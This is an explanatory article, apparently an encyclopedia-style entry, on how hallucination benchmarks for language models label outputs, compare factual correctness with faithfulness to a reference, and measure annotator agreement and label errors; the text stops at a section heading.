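# How reliable are the truth labels behind hallucination benchmarks

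## What hallucination benchmarks label and who assigns the labels

In research on language models, a hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that is unsupported by the material the model was given. A hallucination benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for labelling each model output as hallucinated or not. This labelling rule may be a word-overlap threshold, a prompt that asks a second language model for a verdict, or a guideline for human annotators. Researchers treat the resulting labels as the truth when they compare how often different models hallucinate and when they test detectors, which are methods that score outputs by how likely they are to be hallucinated.

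Two annotators can disagree without either making a mistake if one looks for false claims and the other looks for claims that the reference answer does not support. Suppose a benchmark contains the question "What is the capital of France?" with the reference answer "Paris", and a model replies "Paris, which lies on the Seine." The first annotator labels the reply correct because everything in it is true, while the second labels it hallucinated because the reference answer does not mention the Seine.

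### Two criteria and four cases

Looking for false claims means applying the criterion of factual correctness. Looking for unsupported claims means applying the criterion of reference faithfulness. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write both as formulas. Let $a$ be the answer, $R$ the set of reference answers, and claims($a$) the individual factual claims that the answer makes. The notation $R \models c$ means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for claim $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ means that it contradicts $c$. Three sets drawn from claims($a$) are enough to state both criteria: $U$ holds the claims that the reference does not support, $X$ the claims that it contradicts, and $F$ the claims that are verifiable but not true. Then

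$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R)=\mathbf{1}[U\neq\varnothing]$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R)=\mathbf{1}[X\cup F\neq\varnothing]$$

$\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals 1, meaning "hallucinated", when the condition in the brackets holds, and 0 when it does not. The first condition holds if $U$ has at least one member, and the second if $X$ or $F$ has one. A claim is verifiable if it states something specific, such as a date, a name or a number. It counts as true if the annotators judge it correct, and they may search Wikipedia or the web when the reference is not enough to decide. The criteria differ only because a reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it.

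| Case | Answer (reference: "Paris") | $y_{\text{faith}}$ | $y_{\text{fact}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct core alone | "Paris" | 0 | 0 |
| Correct core, false detail | "Paris, founded in 1887" | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong core | "Lyon" | 1 | 1 |
| Correct core, true addition | "Paris, which lies on the Seine" | 1 | 0 |

"Paris" alone makes no claim beyond the reference, so it passes on both criteria. The answer with the founding date of 1887 fails on both because the date is false and absent from the reference. The label applies to the whole answer, so one false detail makes it fail even if the rest is correct. "Lyon" contradicts the reference and fails on both. The two criteria disagree only on the answer with the true addition. A reply of "I am not sure" gets 0 from either formula because it makes no factual claim. It may be useless to the person who asked, but neither criterion measures usefulness.

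If the reference is correct, judging answers by faithfulness to the reference instead of factual correctness can only add hallucination labels. A correct reference does not support false claims, so every answer that fails on factual correctness also fails on faithfulness. The added labels go to answers that contain information missing from the reference. Valjakka and colleagues then measured this imbalance on 900 answers.

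Neither formula protects against a wrong reference. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which the context says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998. The answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the context. The formula for factual correctness also returns 1, because it counts any contradiction of the reference as a hallucination, so it measures truth only when the reference is true.

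The appropriate criterion depends on the task. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give a model a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and ask where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on open questions might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues argue that a benchmark has to specify three things before its labels are meaningful: what counts as true, which part of that the model can see, and which source prevails when two conflict. Under their definition, an output contains a hallucination only if it makes a claim that is false by those settings. A claim that nobody can evaluate is labelled "unknown" and does not count as a hallucination,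 which makes their definition more lenient than reference faithfulness.

Valjakka and colleagues criticize benchmarks of general-knowledge questions because the builders want to measure factual correctness, but the labelling rule measures faithfulness to a reference of one or two words. They do not object to faithfulness as such. A person who asks for a summary of a contract wants what is in the contract, and a true remark about contract law from elsewhere is out of place.

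### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Much of the literature uses an older pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, that partly overlaps with these criteria. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles and counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the article. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article. For example, one system called Sadiq Khan, a candidate for mayor of London, a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the article. One summary gave the year of the election as 2016, which was correct but did not appear in the article. The journalist who wrote the reference summary had also included the year.

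*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) made the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" standard. It defines intrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the source and extrinsic ones as those that cannot be verified from it. In the notation above, a claim $c$ is intrinsic if $R \models \neg c$ and extrinsic if $R$ neither supports nor contradicts it. The survey adds that an extrinsic hallucination is not always an error. $R$ does not determine whether such a claim is true.

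In 2020, Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were erroneous, so an annotator who treated "unsupported" as "false" would seldom have been wrong. But their systems were small by later standards, and those pretrained on large amounts of text already had the highest share of extrinsic hallucinations that were true. If that trend continued as models learned more facts, reference faithfulness has become a worse stand-in for factual correctness.

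Later papers kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changed their meanings. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) stays close to the survey. It calls a hallucination intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the context the model received, and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from that context. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as text that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and its intrinsic category covers text that the input contradicts or does not support. The two papers would therefore give different labels to a true detail that a model learned in training and added to a summary of an article that lacks it. The detail is extrinsic under Chen and colleagues' definition, but intrinsic under Bang and colleagues', because it agrees with the training data and the input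 does not support it.

Bang and colleagues also distinguish hallucination from factual error. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. The answer "Tokyo" is out of date, but they don't count it as a hallucination because it agrees with what the model learned. If a model is given a document that says the 2024 Olympics were held on Mars and answers "Paris", they do count that as a hallucination, because the answer contradicts the document even though it is correct. They argue that the distinction matters because the remedies differ. A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, but that doesn't update its knowledge. The drawback of their definition is that outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained. Bang and colleagues assume that it includes Wikipedia and use Wikipedia to build their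 questions.

Two detectors scored on different benchmarks may therefore have faced different tasks with the same name. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) states that comparing performance across such benchmarks "partly compares definitions rather than methods".

### Four ways of making labels

Benchmark builders get labels in four main ways. They write false texts on purpose, compare answers with an answer key, have people mark up natural outputs, or split long texts into claims and check each claim.

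#### Constructed false answers

For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write 30,000 false texts, 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and summarisation. For question answering, ChatGPT was given background knowledge, a question and the right answer, and was told to write an answer that sounds plausible but is factually incorrect. In a worked example in the prompt, the question is which highway leads to Zilpo Road in Kentucky, the right answer is U.S. Highway 60, and the false answer is U.S. Highway 70. ChatGPT wrote two candidates per item, one from a single long instruction and one from step-by-step instructions. It was then prompted to select the more plausible one for the benchmark.

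Each text's source determines its label. The output of this process is labeled hallucinated, the original dataset's answer is labeled correct, and the process doesn't include a human check of either label. Chen and colleagues point out that either label can therefore be wrong. A model may fail to follow the instruction and write something true, which is then labeled hallucinated, while a text labeled correct may contain a natural hallucination, one that a model produced while trying to do its task.

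The wording of the prompts could also have produced wrong labels in two other ways. One of the four patterns that ChatGPT could follow was to give an answer that is too general or too specific. "A U.S. highway" is too general an answer to the question about Zilpo Road, but it is not false, so it should not be labelled a hallucination if the standard is factual correctness. The instruction in the selection prompt was to choose the answer that is best, correct and free of hallucination. If one of the two candidates happened to be true, an accurate selector would have picked it, so this step may have concentrated mislabelled items in the benchmark. The prompt also allowed the false answer to be about five words longer than the right one, so length may be a clue to the label.

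In a smaller part of HaluEval, people labelled 5,000 ChatGPT responses to ordinary user requests and found hallucinations in 977 of them. A "yes" label in this part can mean that a statement is false, unverifiable or irrelevant, because the labelling guideline covered all three.

#### Answer keys with a matching rule

SimpleQA, a benchmark from OpenAI, consists of 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how people wrote and checked them. One person wrote each question and answer, with a link to a supporting web page. A second person answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the question stayed only if the two answers matched. When researchers test a model, ChatGPT acts as an LLM judge, a language model that labels another model's output. It compares the model's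 answer with the reference answer and gives one of three grades. An answer is "correct" if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it, "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with hedging, and "not attempted" otherwise.

This rule differs from both criteria. Asked which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, a model may name Wout Weghorst and add the minutes of the goals. The answer counts as correct, as it would under factual correctness if the minutes are right, but the definition does not require the judge to check them. "Paris, founded in 1887" would pass under a literal reading of the rule because it contains "Paris" and does not contradict it, although it fails both criteria above. This matters little for questions that invite answers of a word or two, but it would matter more if someone applied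 the same rule to models that tend to elaborate.

A label can be wrong if both people relied on the same mistaken source for the answer key, if the question has more than one defensible answer, or if the judge misjudges whether a response matches the key. Wei and colleagues estimate the benchmark's own error rate at around 3%.

Researchers who test detectors often take an older question set with short reference answers, generate new answers with a model, and let a formula do the matching. A common choice is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. In its usual form it combines two fractions, the share of the answer's words and the share of the reference's words that belong to this sequence, by their harmonic mean. For "Paris, which lies on the Seine" the shared sequence is one word long. It makes up one sixth of the answer and all of the reference,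 which gives

$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2\times\frac{1}{6}\times 1}{\frac{1}{6}+1}=\frac{2}{7}\approx 0.29.$$

Valjakka and colleagues list the thresholds used in earlier detector papers. Qiu and Miikkulainen count an answer as correct if it scores above 0.3, while Yin and colleagues require at least 0.5. The true answer about the Seine falls short of both thresholds. Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a sentence-length answer meant the same as the expected one. This method doesn't depend on exact wording, but it still doesn't check whether added information is true.

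#### People annotating natural outputs

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents and a model answers from them. Its 17,790 responses come from six models that answered questions, summarised news and wrote descriptions of businesses from structured data. Two annotators independently marked the exact hallucinated words in each response, and a third review followed where their marks differed considerably. In one case, the source recommended 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy for good ultrasound pictures and 24 to 30 weeks for the best ones. A model gave 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures, and the annotators marked the phrase as conflicting with the source.

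An annotator could miss the error in that example because both numbers are in the source, and only a careful reader notices that they belong to a different adjective. Long sources and subtle changes make such oversights more likely. The labels also depend on the guideline. Niu and colleagues chose to label information as hallucinated when the source does not mention it, even if it may be true, such as a remark that a restaurant takes credit cards. They also chose to label it a hallucination when a field in the business data was empty and a model wrote that the business lacked that feature, though another team could have decided otherwise without misreading anything.

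Niu and colleagues marked the spans that either decision affected, so that other researchers can remove those spans and recompute the labels. The mark means only that a statement may be true, so the dataset still does not test factual correctness.

#### Splitting text into claims

A biography of 150 words can contain dozens of facts, some right and some wrong, and a single label for the whole text hides the mixture. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore split each text into atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information each, and checked every one against a knowledge source $C$. If $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in a text $y$, its score is

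$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbf{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C],$$

and a model's score is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts that it did not decline to answer. A text with three facts, two of which have support, scores 0.67. In the human version of the test, Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and used English Wikipedia as the source. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which had access to a search engine, 71.5%.

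The formula rests on three assumptions: that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because these assumptions hold reasonably well there. The score also does not penalize omissions, so a model that writes three safe sentences can score higher than one that writes a full biography.

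*OpenFActScore* (2025) separates the method into extracting facts and validating them, and each step can introduce errors. During extraction, a fact may lose the context that made it true, or two facts may stay joined. During validation, the checker may look in the wrong place, or the reference may lack the information. Surprised that PerplexityAI scored so low despite its search engine, Min and colleagues sorted a random 30 of its "not supported" facts by kind of error and found examples of both validation problems. In three cases the annotators had erred. One fact, that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, appeared in Wikipedia's article on the newspaper but not in its article on Arbore. In another case Wikipedia contradicted itself. In seven more, the main evidence against the fact was that Wikipedia did not mention it where one would expect a mention, for instance that an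 actor had donated to charity. Thirty facts from one system are too few to estimate an error rate, but the seven cases show that checking each claim separately does not determine whether a label measures factual correctness or faithfulness to a reference. Here the labels measure faithfulness to an encyclopedia, which is closer to factual correctness than faithfulness to a one-word key because an encyclopedia has fewer gaps.

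### Scoring models and scoring detectors

SimpleQA and FActScore measure how factually accurate models' answers are. A model's result is a count or an average of the labels on its answers. In the SimpleQA tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 60.8% of the questions incorrectly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36.1%. Claude's figure was lower largely because it left 35% of the questions unattempted. The constructed part of HaluEval tests how well models detect hallucinations. Li and colleagues showed models a text and asked whether it contained a hallucination, and ChatGPT was right on 62.6% of the question-answering items, where guessing would give about 50%. RAGTruth serves both purposes. Chen and colleagues compared 23 existing detection benchmarks against seven desirable properties, including natural outputs and human-verified labels, and found none that had all seven.

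Label errors affect measurements of a model's hallucination rate differently from evaluations of a hallucination detector. Suppose annotators wrongly mark ten correct answers as hallucinated and overlook ten real hallucinations. The errors cancel, so the model's measured hallucination rate is still correct. The detector's score can still be wrong, because it depends on which answers are labeled as hallucinated.

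Four measures of detector quality recur in this literature. The table shows ten invented answers, each with its label under factual correctness and a detector's score, where a higher score means "more likely hallucinated".

| Answer | Detector score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | hallucinated |
| B | 0.90 | hallucinated |
| C | 0.80 | correct |
| D | 0.70 | hallucinated |
| E | 0.60 | correct |
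| F | 0.45 | correct |
| G | 0.40 | hallucinated |
| H | 0.30 | correct |
| I | 0.20 | correct |
| J | 0.10 | correct |

Suppose the detector raises a flag at every score above 0.5. It flags five answers, A to E, and three of them have the label "hallucinated". Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, here 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, here 3/4 = 0.75, since it misses G. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

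$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.60\times 0.75}{0.60+0.75}\approx 0.67.$$

All three depend on the threshold. At 0.35 the detector would flag seven answers and catch all four hallucinations, so recall would rise to 1 while precision fell to 4/7, or 0.57. A detector can get high recall by flagging nearly everything, which is why F1 combines recall with precision. On RAGTruth, for example, a prompted GPT-4-turbo reached 97.9% recall but only 46.9% precision, for an F1 of 63.4%.

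AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. The detector ranks 20 of them correctly, which gives an AUROC of 20/24, or 0.83. It misranks D against C, and G against C, E and F.

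Suppose answer C is the reply about the Seine and the other nine answers get the same label under either criterion. Under reference faithfulness, C becomes a hallucination, so the detector's high score for it now counts as correct. Precision, recall and F1 all become 0.80. The detector now ranks 23 of 25 pairs correctly, which raises AUROC to 0.92, although every score in the table is unchanged.

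## How often human annotators agree

Because a single changed label can alter a detector's score this much, it matters how often two people would label the same answer differently. Benchmark builders measure this by having two or more annotators label the same outputs independently, and usually report a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Raw agreement is the share of outputs that two annotators label alike. It is a poor guide when hallucinations are rare, because two people who hardly ever mark anything will agree on almost every output. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

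$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each annotator marked as many outputs as before but picked them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Suppose two annotators label 100 answers and agree on 90 of them:

| | Each marks 50 answers | Each marks 7 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark the answer | 45 | 2 |
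| Only one marks it | 10 | 10 |
| Neither marks it | 45 | 88 |
| Raw agreement $p_o$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement $p_e$ | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.07² + 0.93² ≈ 0.87 |
| $\kappa$ | 0.80 | 0.23 |

The lower kappa reflects a real weakness in the labels. When two annotators each mark 7 answers, they have only 2 in common, compared with 45 in common when they each mark 50.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead of agreements:

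$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the share of label pairs that differ, and $D_e$ is the share that would differ if one drew pairs at random from all the labels. The two alphas in the example are 0.80 and 0.24, almost the same as the kappas. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and on a graded scale it can treat labels that are close together as a smaller disagreement. Fleiss' kappa also handles more than two annotators.

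Some researchers prefer a coefficient that does not depend on how common hallucinations are. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of alpha that calculates chance disagreement as if annotators picked "hallucinated" and "correct" equally often. Both columns of the table would then score 0.80. This version makes samples with different hallucination rates easier to compare, but it hides that the annotators in the right-hand column mostly marked different answers.

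### Published agreement figures

Annotators agree most when they check answers to factual questions against an answer key. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for systems that detect hallucinations in Arabic. For one of its datasets, two annotators compared 17 models' answers to 827 questions with verified answers and supporting evidence.

Agreement is much lower for summaries of long conversations. In *TOFUEVAL*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) used broadcast interviews and city council meetings of 800 to 1,200 words. Professional linguists judged whether each sentence of a summary was consistent with the conversation.

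Four other studies used tasks of intermediate difficulty. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, mark up summaries of shorter passages. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (Chang, Tomanek and colleagues, 2024) gave a model a list of arguments for and against a position and had annotators look for arguments in its answer that were not on the list. *HalluVerse25* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin, 2025) used GPT-4 to insert errors into biographical sentences and asked native speakers to identify the type of each error. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) had annotators mark unsupported words in news summaries, dialogue turns and restaurant descriptions.

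| Study | Unit and task | Annotators per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alansari and colleagues | Answer, checked against a verified answer and evidence | 2 | $\kappa$ 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model |
| Abdaljalil and colleagues | Edited sentence shown beside the original, type of error | 2 | $\kappa$ 0.75 English, 0.72 Arabic, 0.81 Turkish |
| Bao and colleagues | Summary, checked against a passage | 2 or 3 | $\alpha$ 0.748, 0.679 or 0.58, depending on the classes |
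| Chang and colleagues | Answer, checked against a list of arguments | 5 | $\alpha$ 0.60 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Response, checked against its source | 3 | Fleiss' $\kappa$ 0.39, 0.50 and 0.55 for the three tasks |
| Tang and colleagues | Summary sentence, checked against a long conversation | 2, for a subset | $\kappa$ 0.42 interviews, 0.34 meetings |

### Why the figures differ

An annotator who works from a long source has to find the relevant passage before judging a claim. The study by CH-Wang and colleagues offers a fairly clean comparison of sources, since one model wrote all the responses and the number of annotators stayed the same. Agreement was 0.39 when the source was a news article, 0.50 when it was one sentence of background knowledge for a dialogue, and 0.55 when it was a short list of facts about a restaurant. The rarity of hallucinations doesn't explain the gap between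 news and dialogue. The final labels marked hallucinations in 28% of the summaries and 70% of the dialogue turns, but those rates give similar levels of chance agreement, about 60% and 58%. Valjakka and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.808 on 300 answers to general-knowledge questions, where the reference is a few words long.

Annotators can also apply different criteria without noticing. Tang and colleagues asked annotators to explain in writing why they marked each inconsistent sentence. The reason was often that the summary left something out or strayed from the requested topic, although neither fault makes a sentence inconsistent with its source. Tang and colleagues report that agreement on their three annotation questions rose from 0.1 to 0.3 after further training.

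Agreement falls when the labels distinguish degrees of severity. Bao and colleagues used four labels: "consistent", "benign" for an unsupported statement that a reader would accept, "questionable" for one that people may classify differently, and "unwanted". Each summary took the worst label an annotator gave to any part of it. Alpha was 0.748 for the "consistent" and "unwanted" classes. It fell to 0.679 when "benign" counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when "questionable" became a third class. The last figure is low partly because "questionable" is defined as the label for cases on which people differ. Agreement also fell with finer labels in the Arabic dataset *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), where kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for its broad type and 0.80 for its narrow type. The reviewers worked from records that already carried an expert's labels, which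 may have raised all three values.

The benchmark's results also depend on which classes count as hallucinations. In FaithBench, GPT-4o's hallucination rate is 39% if only "unwanted" counts and 66% if all three classes count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth of ten models under the narrower definition and ties for seventh under the broader one.

Annotators agree more easily on constructed hallucinations, which people or prompted models write on purpose, than on natural ones. In one HalluVerse25 item, GPT-4 changed the founder of the National Awakening Party into the founder of the Democratic Party of Japan. The annotators saw both sentences, so they could find the change without checking any facts. Their kappa therefore mostly measures agreement about the type of error. A later dataset with the same design, *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), has an average kappa of 0.83. Mickus and colleagues compared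 constructed and natural hallucinations in descriptions of images. Their annotators agreed most on errors that people had written and least on a random sample of model outputs. A high kappa on constructed items is weak evidence that annotators would agree on natural ones.

Agreement also depends on whether it is measured before or after annotators discuss their differences. FaithBench annotators first worked alone, then discussed their differences. Agreement was as low as 0 in some cases in the first round and rose considerably in the second. The published values appear to be from the second round, whereas Abdaljalil, CH-Wang and their colleagues measured agreement before resolving differences. Agreement after discussion shows how well a group can settle its differences, but it does not show how reliable a label is when one person works alone.

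### Agreement on the exact words

Two annotators may agree that an answer contains a hallucination and still mark different words. In an example from Mickus and colleagues, a model described a photograph in French and wrote that a black sheep was grazing with its head down. All three annotators agreed that the hallucination was an invention, but one marked four short phrases, another marked two longer stretches, and the third marked the whole answer. A common measure of overlap divides the number of characters both annotators marked by the number at least one marked. Its average over the three pairs of annotators is about 0.59.

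*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a dataset of 20,000 image descriptions in four languages, used in a hallucination detection competition that ran until the summer of 2026. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), which describes one entry, reports that 80% to 86% of the characters marked by any annotator were marked by only one of the three. Some annotators marked true details attached to a misidentified object. Some also marked correct guesses about where a photograph was taken, because nothing in the picture stated the location.

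Mu-SHROOM, an earlier round of the same series, covered 14 languages in 2025. For each stretch of text, its organisers published both the share of annotators who marked it (the soft label) and the majority verdict (the hard label). The raw annotations and annotator identifiers are also public, according to ODESIA's catalogue entry *mu shroom 2025 es* (2025), so other researchers can recompute the labels with a different voting rule.

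Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, examined the Chinese part of Mu-SHROOM and found odd boundaries. In one answer the hard label covered only two of the three characters in the word for "producer". They tried another method on 150 of the answers. Participants rewrote each answer to make it true, and any words they deleted counted as hallucinated. For a token $i$, a word or part of a word, that $k_i$ of $n$ annotators marked, the agreement was

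$$a_i=1-\frac{k_i(n-k_i)}{n(n-1)/2},$$

which is the share of annotator pairs who treated the token alike. The average was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for the original marks. Annotators who tossed a coin for every token would average 0.50.

The improvement may not be due entirely to rewriting, because the rewriters could use Google or GPT-4o, while the original annotators had only Wikipedia. Rewriters can also delete true statements. One answer wrongly named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it won the Palme d'Or. The rewriter corrected the title and removed the sentence about the prize, which was true but no longer fitted the corrected answer.

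### A failed replication of crowd-counted errors

Agreement within one group of annotators doesn't guarantee that another group would get the same result. In *A bad way to measure hallucination*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter describes attempts to repeat a 2021 experiment by Pudupully and Lapata. Crowd workers saw data about a basketball game and counted the incorrect facts in sentences from a news story about it. One sentence said the Warriors pulled away at the end by outscoring the Nuggets 42–25 in the final 12 minutes. It contains three errors, because the score in that period was 25–25, the Warriors did not outscore the Nuggets, and they lost the game.

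| Experiment | Mean errors found in four sentences by human writers |
|---|---|
| Original study, crowd workers | 0.07 |
| First replication, crowd workers | 0.66 |
| Second replication, crowd workers | 1.525 |
| Second replication, colleagues and students | 0.0625 |

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest. Many papers had copied this counting method since 2017. Reiter suspects that some workers did not know whether to count errors in wording as well as in numbers, and that others did not look carefully. A more careful count by Thomson and colleagues, using a method Reiter helped develop, found 1.58 errors per whole story, which he estimates is about 0.5 per four sentences. He recommends having annotators mark each error before anyone counts them, which also leaves a record that others can check.

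### Errors that annotators miss

Annotators can agree perfectly and still produce poor labels, because they can miss the same errors. Suppose 20 of 100 passages contain an error, 8 of them obvious and 12 subtle. If two annotators both flag only the 8 passages with obvious errors, their kappa is 1, but they have found 40% of the errors.

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) looked for missed errors in 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. For 140 of these, the prompt told the model to insert a factual error. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers marked errors in each section of the answers, which were split at line breaks. Most answers had at least two of these first-pass annotators. The analysis covers the 1,741 sections that all their first-pass annotators considered to contain a claim.

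Pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of their judgments, but alpha was only 0.15. Nearly all the agreement was on sections that both considered correct. When at least one annotator in a pair marked an error, both did in only 13% of cases. Medical subject matter alone does not explain the low alpha, since two evaluators with medical backgrounds in *ClinHallu* (2026) reached kappas of 0.82 to 0.92. They labelled whether answers were correct and whether hallucinations occurred at three stages of a model's reasoning.

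Cecil and Freedman then prompted GPT-5 to look for errors in the same sections. They selected 834 sections for review, most of them because the annotators had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. Medical experts gave a verdict on each section, read the comments from the annotators and GPT-5, and could then revise their verdict. Separately, fact-checkers compared the sections with published evidence. The medical experts found errors in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596.

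An individual first-pass annotator found only about 20% of the errors, whichever set of verdicts is used. The medical professionals did worse than the other annotators. Actual recall may be even lower, because the reviewers saw few of the sections that all the annotators and GPT-5 had marked as correct.

Majority voting cannot fix labels like these. If each of five annotators independently has a 20% chance of noticing an error, at least one will notice it 67% of the time, but three or more will notice it only 6% of the time, so a majority vote would discard most of the errors that someone found.

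Missing labels can make a good detector appear to have very low precision. When Cecil and Freedman used only the sections on which all first-pass annotators agreed, the reference set contained just six labeled errors, and GPT-5's precision was 2%. With the reviewed labels, it was 90%. GPT-5 had an advantage in this comparison because its output helped determine which sections the reviewers saw. In new runs, which had no influence on the selection, its precision was still 81% to 82%.

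Two features of the review may have inflated the number of missed errors. The medical experts found errors 65% of the time at first and 85% of the time after reading the comments, so a persuasive but mistaken comment could have changed some verdicts. The labelling rule also became broader, since the first-pass guidelines did not require annotators to verify citations, while the medical experts could count a nonexistent publication as a minor error. But about half of the sections where the experts found errors involved medical information other than numbers or citations, so the broader rule is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

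The reviewers disagreed with each other as well. Two medical experts judged each of 114 sections and agreed on 92 (81%), both finding an error in 90 and no error in 2. Alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.05, because the experts differed 19% of the time and random pairs drawn from all their verdicts would have differed about 20% of the time. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 137 of 203 sections. One expert's verdict is therefore not a secure truth label for a disputed section. These sections were unusually contentious, though, so the figures don't show how often experts would disagree about ordinary chatbot answers.

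Cecil and Freedman repeated part of the procedure on MedExpert, a benchmark of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. GPT-5 found possible errors in 65 sections where the benchmark had marked none, and medical experts confirmed 51 of them. One confirmed error, about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, could affect a patient's safety, while another, about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, was unlikely to cause harm. MedExpert's builders had focused on clinical harm, so some of the 51 were outside their labelling rule.

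### Disagreement as error or as ambiguity

Many benchmark builders treat disagreement as error and try to remove it. After measuring agreement, Tang and colleagues reread the explanations for sentences marked inconsistent and removed the marks that did not fit their definition. This eliminated false alarms, but it could not catch errors the annotators had missed, because unmarked sentences had no explanations to reread.

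Others treat some disagreement as information about the output and preserve it. In *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Mickus, Zosa and colleagues released all five votes on each of 4,000 translations, paraphrases and definitions for SHROOM, the first competition in the series. Annotators split three to two on 29% to 32% of the outputs. In one case, they disagreed about whether "cigarette" can mean anything that people smoke or only tobacco. The organisers also reviewed 200 judgments, half of them from the five fastest annotators, and could reconstruct a reason for each. They concluded that hallucination is a matter of degree.

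The votes alone do not establish that the outputs are ambiguous. If every output had a clear answer and each of five annotators independently got it wrong 20% of the time, the votes on about 26% of outputs would still split three to two. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that a larger pool of annotators might have produced clearer majorities. The review of individual judgments is better evidence, although an annotator can have an understandable reason for a judgment and still be wrong.

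SHROOM scored detectors on accuracy, which measured how often they matched the majority of annotators, and calibration, which measured how closely their probabilities followed the share of annotators who voted "hallucination". The best systems got 15% to 19% of the outputs wrong. A detector that was right on every clear case and guessed on the 30% where annotators were split would get 15% wrong, so differences among the leading systems may be a poor measure of their ability to recognise clear hallucinations.

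Chang and colleagues separated full errors, such as an argument that was not on the list, from ambiguous ones, such as changing "consensus" to "unanimity". Their detector had an AUROC of 0.953 on full errors and 0.851 on ambiguous ones. A single score for both kinds would have hidden this difference, though some of it may arise because the detector was trained only on full errors.

Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them missed an error, and sometimes because they judge the same text differently. Oversights are common in long texts, and recording them as ambiguity would be a mistake. Differences over what a word means or how serious an unsupported remark is can remain after careful reading, and a yes-or-no label then looks more certain than it is. A soft label of 0.2 may mean that one attentive annotator found a real error, or that one strict annotator objected to a harmless phrase.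 Statistical methods such as the Dawid-Skene model can estimate annotators' reliability from their individual votes, but telling these two cases apart for a particular output usually requires the annotator's written reason.

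## What relabelling studies found

Repeat annotation shows roughly how unreliable labels are, but not which published labels are wrong or how much they distort a benchmark's results. To find out, several teams have rechecked published labels and scored the same models on the old and new ones. Careful checking is slow, so most teams first have language models judge every item, and people then read only the items where a model disagrees with the published label.

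### Disputed labels in fact-checking datasets

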